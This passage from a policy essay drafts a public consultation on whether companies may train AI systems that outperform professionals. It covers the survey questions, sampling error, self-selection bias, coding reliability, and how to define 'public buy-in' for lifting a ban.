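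After question 2, respondents would read a description that never uses the term AGI:

> Some companies want to train AI systems that would do most computer-based work better than skilled professionals. One system could, for example, run a research project, design a new medicine, write and repair software, and negotiate a contract. Today's systems already do some of this. People disagree about how soon one system will do all of it and how safe that system would be. The government has not decided whether companies may train such a system.

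The description covers only a system's ability, and question 8 covers whether the system may act without a person's approval. Respondents would also see three options.

| Option | What it means | Main advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Companies may train such systems under existing law | Benefits arrive soonest | The government may be able to act only after serious harm |
| License | A company needs a regulator's approval, based on independent safety tests, before training and again before release | The regulator can stop a dangerous project early | Benefits arrive later, someone must pay for the regulator, and tests may miss dangers |
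| Ban for now | No company may train such systems until Parliament votes to lift the ban | The country avoids creating the danger itself | Benefits may arrive much later or never, inspectors need access to data centres, and foreign companies may go ahead |

A real consultation document would replace "later" with estimates in years and pounds, and give a range where experts disagree. Every closed question would offer "don't know" as an answer.

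1. "What, if anything, have you changed about your work, studies or savings in the past year, and why?" (Open text.) This is the question on personal preparation. It comes first and doesn't mention AI, to guard against people giving AI as a reason only because the form suggested it.

2. "What, if anything, would you like the government to do about AI?" (Open text.) Asking this before the description guards against mistaking the organisers' concerns for the public's.

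3. "If companies train such systems under today's rules, how likely is it that within ten years an incident involving AI will kill at least a million people? How likely is it that AI will lead to treatments that save at least a million lives a year? If Britain banned such training, how likely is it that a foreign company would train such a system within five years?" (A number from 0 to 100 for each.) These are questions of fact, and they guard against mistaking a different forecast for a different set of values.

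4. "Suppose scientists agreed that one such system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing at least a million people, and would otherwise bring major new medicines ten years sooner. Should the government allow a company to train it?" (Yes or no.) This is a question of value. The form picks one of four risks at random for each person: 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Stating the risk guards against answers that merely reflect how dangerous people think AI is.

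5. "Which would you prefer: allow or license? License or ban for now? Allow or ban for now?" (One choice from each pair, or "no preference".) The pairs guard against reporting everyone who prefers a ban to no new rules as a supporter of a ban, since many of them may like licensing better than either.

6. "Would you still prefer that option if it had this cost for you?" (Yes or no.) The form names a cost that fits the person's first choice, such as £100 a year in extra tax for licensing, a five-year wait for a medicine a relative needs for the ban, or a higher risk of losing their job for allowing training. This guards against support that exists only while the policy is free.

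7. "Would you make the same choice if no other country adopted the policy? What if the United States and China both did?" (Yes or no to each.) This guards against counting supporters of a joint halt as supporters of a national one.

8. "If companies do train such systems, which conditions matter most? Choose up to three." The answers are independent tests, a person's approval for important actions, a shutdown method that outsiders have checked, full liability for harm, payments to people who lose work, "something else", "no conditions needed" and "no conditions would be enough". The limit of three guards against the result of the 50-statement survey, in which experts agreed with everything.

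9. "Who should make the final decision?" The answers are AI companies, a national regulator, Parliament, voters in a referendum, an international body, "someone else", "I trust none of these" and "nobody should be able to allow it". This guards against lumping together people who distrust every institution, people who oppose the technology and people with no opinion, as the "none of the above" option in RAND's survey may have done.

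10. "What evidence, if any, would change your answers to question 5?" (Open text, or "nothing would".) This guards against treating conditional opposition as permanent, or conditional support as a blank cheque.

A final box would ask which options or questions the form had left out, in case the organisers have repeated Haringey's mistake.

Questions 3 and 4 are most useful together. In question 4, everyone is told the risk. If people who expect a disaster answer it in much the same way as people who don't, the two groups disagree mainly about facts, and better safety research might bring them closer. If their answers still differ, they probably disagree about how much risk is worth taking, which research can't settle.

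With 4,000 respondents, about 1,000 would see each level of risk. The margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4.4 percentage points, or 5.7 with a design effect of 1.7. People find small probabilities hard to judge, so support might be the same at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000, in which case the answers could not be used to set a numerical limit on risk.

The draft has weaknesses that a pilot might not fix. Question 3 mentions mass deaths shortly before people choose a policy, which could make them more likely to choose a ban, so a random half of respondents should answer question 5 first. Some of the drawbacks in question 6 are worse than others, so a larger fall in support for one option wouldn't show that its supporters were less committed. Three open questions will discourage people who dislike writing, though an interviewer could take their answers by telephone.

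### How to run it

The government should put the same ten questions to a probability sample of about 4,000 adults and to anyone else who wants to answer. It should never combine the two sets of results. It would use the sample to estimate what the public thinks, and the open consultation to collect arguments, evidence and objections from people the policy affects. The open consultation would include an optional annex for technical detail, such as what a safety test would cost.

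Running both also makes it possible to measure self-selection. Meng's formula can be turned round to estimate *ρ*, the correlation between responding and holding an opinion:

*ρ* = (open result − sample result) / (σ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*))

Suppose 10,000 of Britain's 55 million adults respond to the open consultation and 80 percent of them prefer a ban to licensing, compared with 60 percent of the sample. Then √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 74, σ is 0.49, and *ρ* is 0.0055. On that question, the 10,000 responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of six people. This estimate assumes that the sample is accurate, which it won't be if many of the people invited decline.

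A mini-public could then consider the hardest trade-offs, which are probably how much risk to accept and whether to act without other countries. Its members would see the arguments from the open consultation, including any the organisers had not thought of. They would answer the ten questions before and after their discussions, and a control group that did not take part in the discussions would answer them at the same times. If the members' answers moved far from the control group's, ministers would have a reason to treat the sample's answers on those two trade-offs as provisional.

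Officials should publish the rules for sorting open answers before the consultation closes, so that nobody can adjust the categories to suit the results. For the OECD consultation, two analysts coded the comments independently and then resolved their differences. Schuett and colleagues don't report how often the two had agreed. A government should, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

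κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 80 percent of comments as opposed to a policy, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, by chance. If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. That is decent but less impressive than 90 percent sounds. The same test works when one coder is an AI model.

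Officials should publish every answer with names removed, along with the weights, the version of each question that each person saw, and the number of template letters. Some open answers will still identify the writer, such as an engineer's description of a fault at a particular company. Officials would have to withhold such passages and state how many they withheld.

Twelve weeks seems a sensible period for responses, given the objections to Canada's 30 days. The government should publish its written reply within another 12 weeks, setting out the main arguments, which ones it accepted and why, and what changed as a result. Under the fourth Gunning principle, ministers must consider the answers but don't have to follow them. If they choose an option that most of the sample rejected, they should explain why in the reply.

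### Two ways to define public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in", but doesn't define the phrase. The draft questions are about a lower level of AI, though similar ones could be used for superintelligence. A government that had banned training would need to decide how to measure buy-in before anyone knew the results, because afterward each side would favour whichever measure suited it.

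One way to define public buy-in is with a polling threshold. Buy-in would exist if at least 60 percent of adults preferred licensing to a continued ban in two probability samples taken six months apart, with "don't know" counted as not in favour. With 4,000 people in each sample and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error is about 2 points, so each poll would have to show 62 percent. Polling twice guards against a temporary shift in opinion but makes the test harder to pass. If true support were exactly 62 percent, each poll would have an even chance of passing, and both would pass only a quarter of the time. At 64 percent, both would pass about 96 percent of the time.

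The 60 percent threshold is arbitrary, however strictly it is calculated, and the choice of question matters more. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 66 percent of likely voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on AI more powerful than today's. The margin of error was 4.2 points, so that result would arguably have met a 60 percent threshold if the poll had used a probability sample. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, only 16 percent counted as "bought in" on superhuman AI. A polling threshold also gives an answer improvised in ten seconds the same weight as one considered for years, and it gives companies a reason to spend heavily on persuasion just before the survey.

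Under the other candidate, buy-in would exist if two-thirds of a mini-public of 300 supported lifting the ban after studying and discussing the evidence, and Parliament then agreed in a recorded vote. A larger group is less likely to reach two-thirds by luck. If 60 percent of the public would support lifting the ban after the same discussions, a random group of 100 would reach two-thirds about 9 percent of the time, and a group of 300 about 1 percent of the time.

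This measures considered opinion better than a poll, and elected politicians would have to answer for the result. But 300 people who have spent several days with experts are no longer typical of the public, and everyone else might still be opposed. Whoever chooses the experts has a lot of influence. A governing party with a large majority could also push the vote through, and then the second condition would add little.

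Either rule would leave out people in other countries, who would share the danger but have no say. Both also favour whatever policy is in force. If the public were evenly split, requiring 60 percent support for a change would keep an existing ban in place but would also block a new one. The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden on those who want to build, which is easy to defend if a mistake could be irreversible. People who expect AI to cure their illness could reply that a delay may be irreversible for them.
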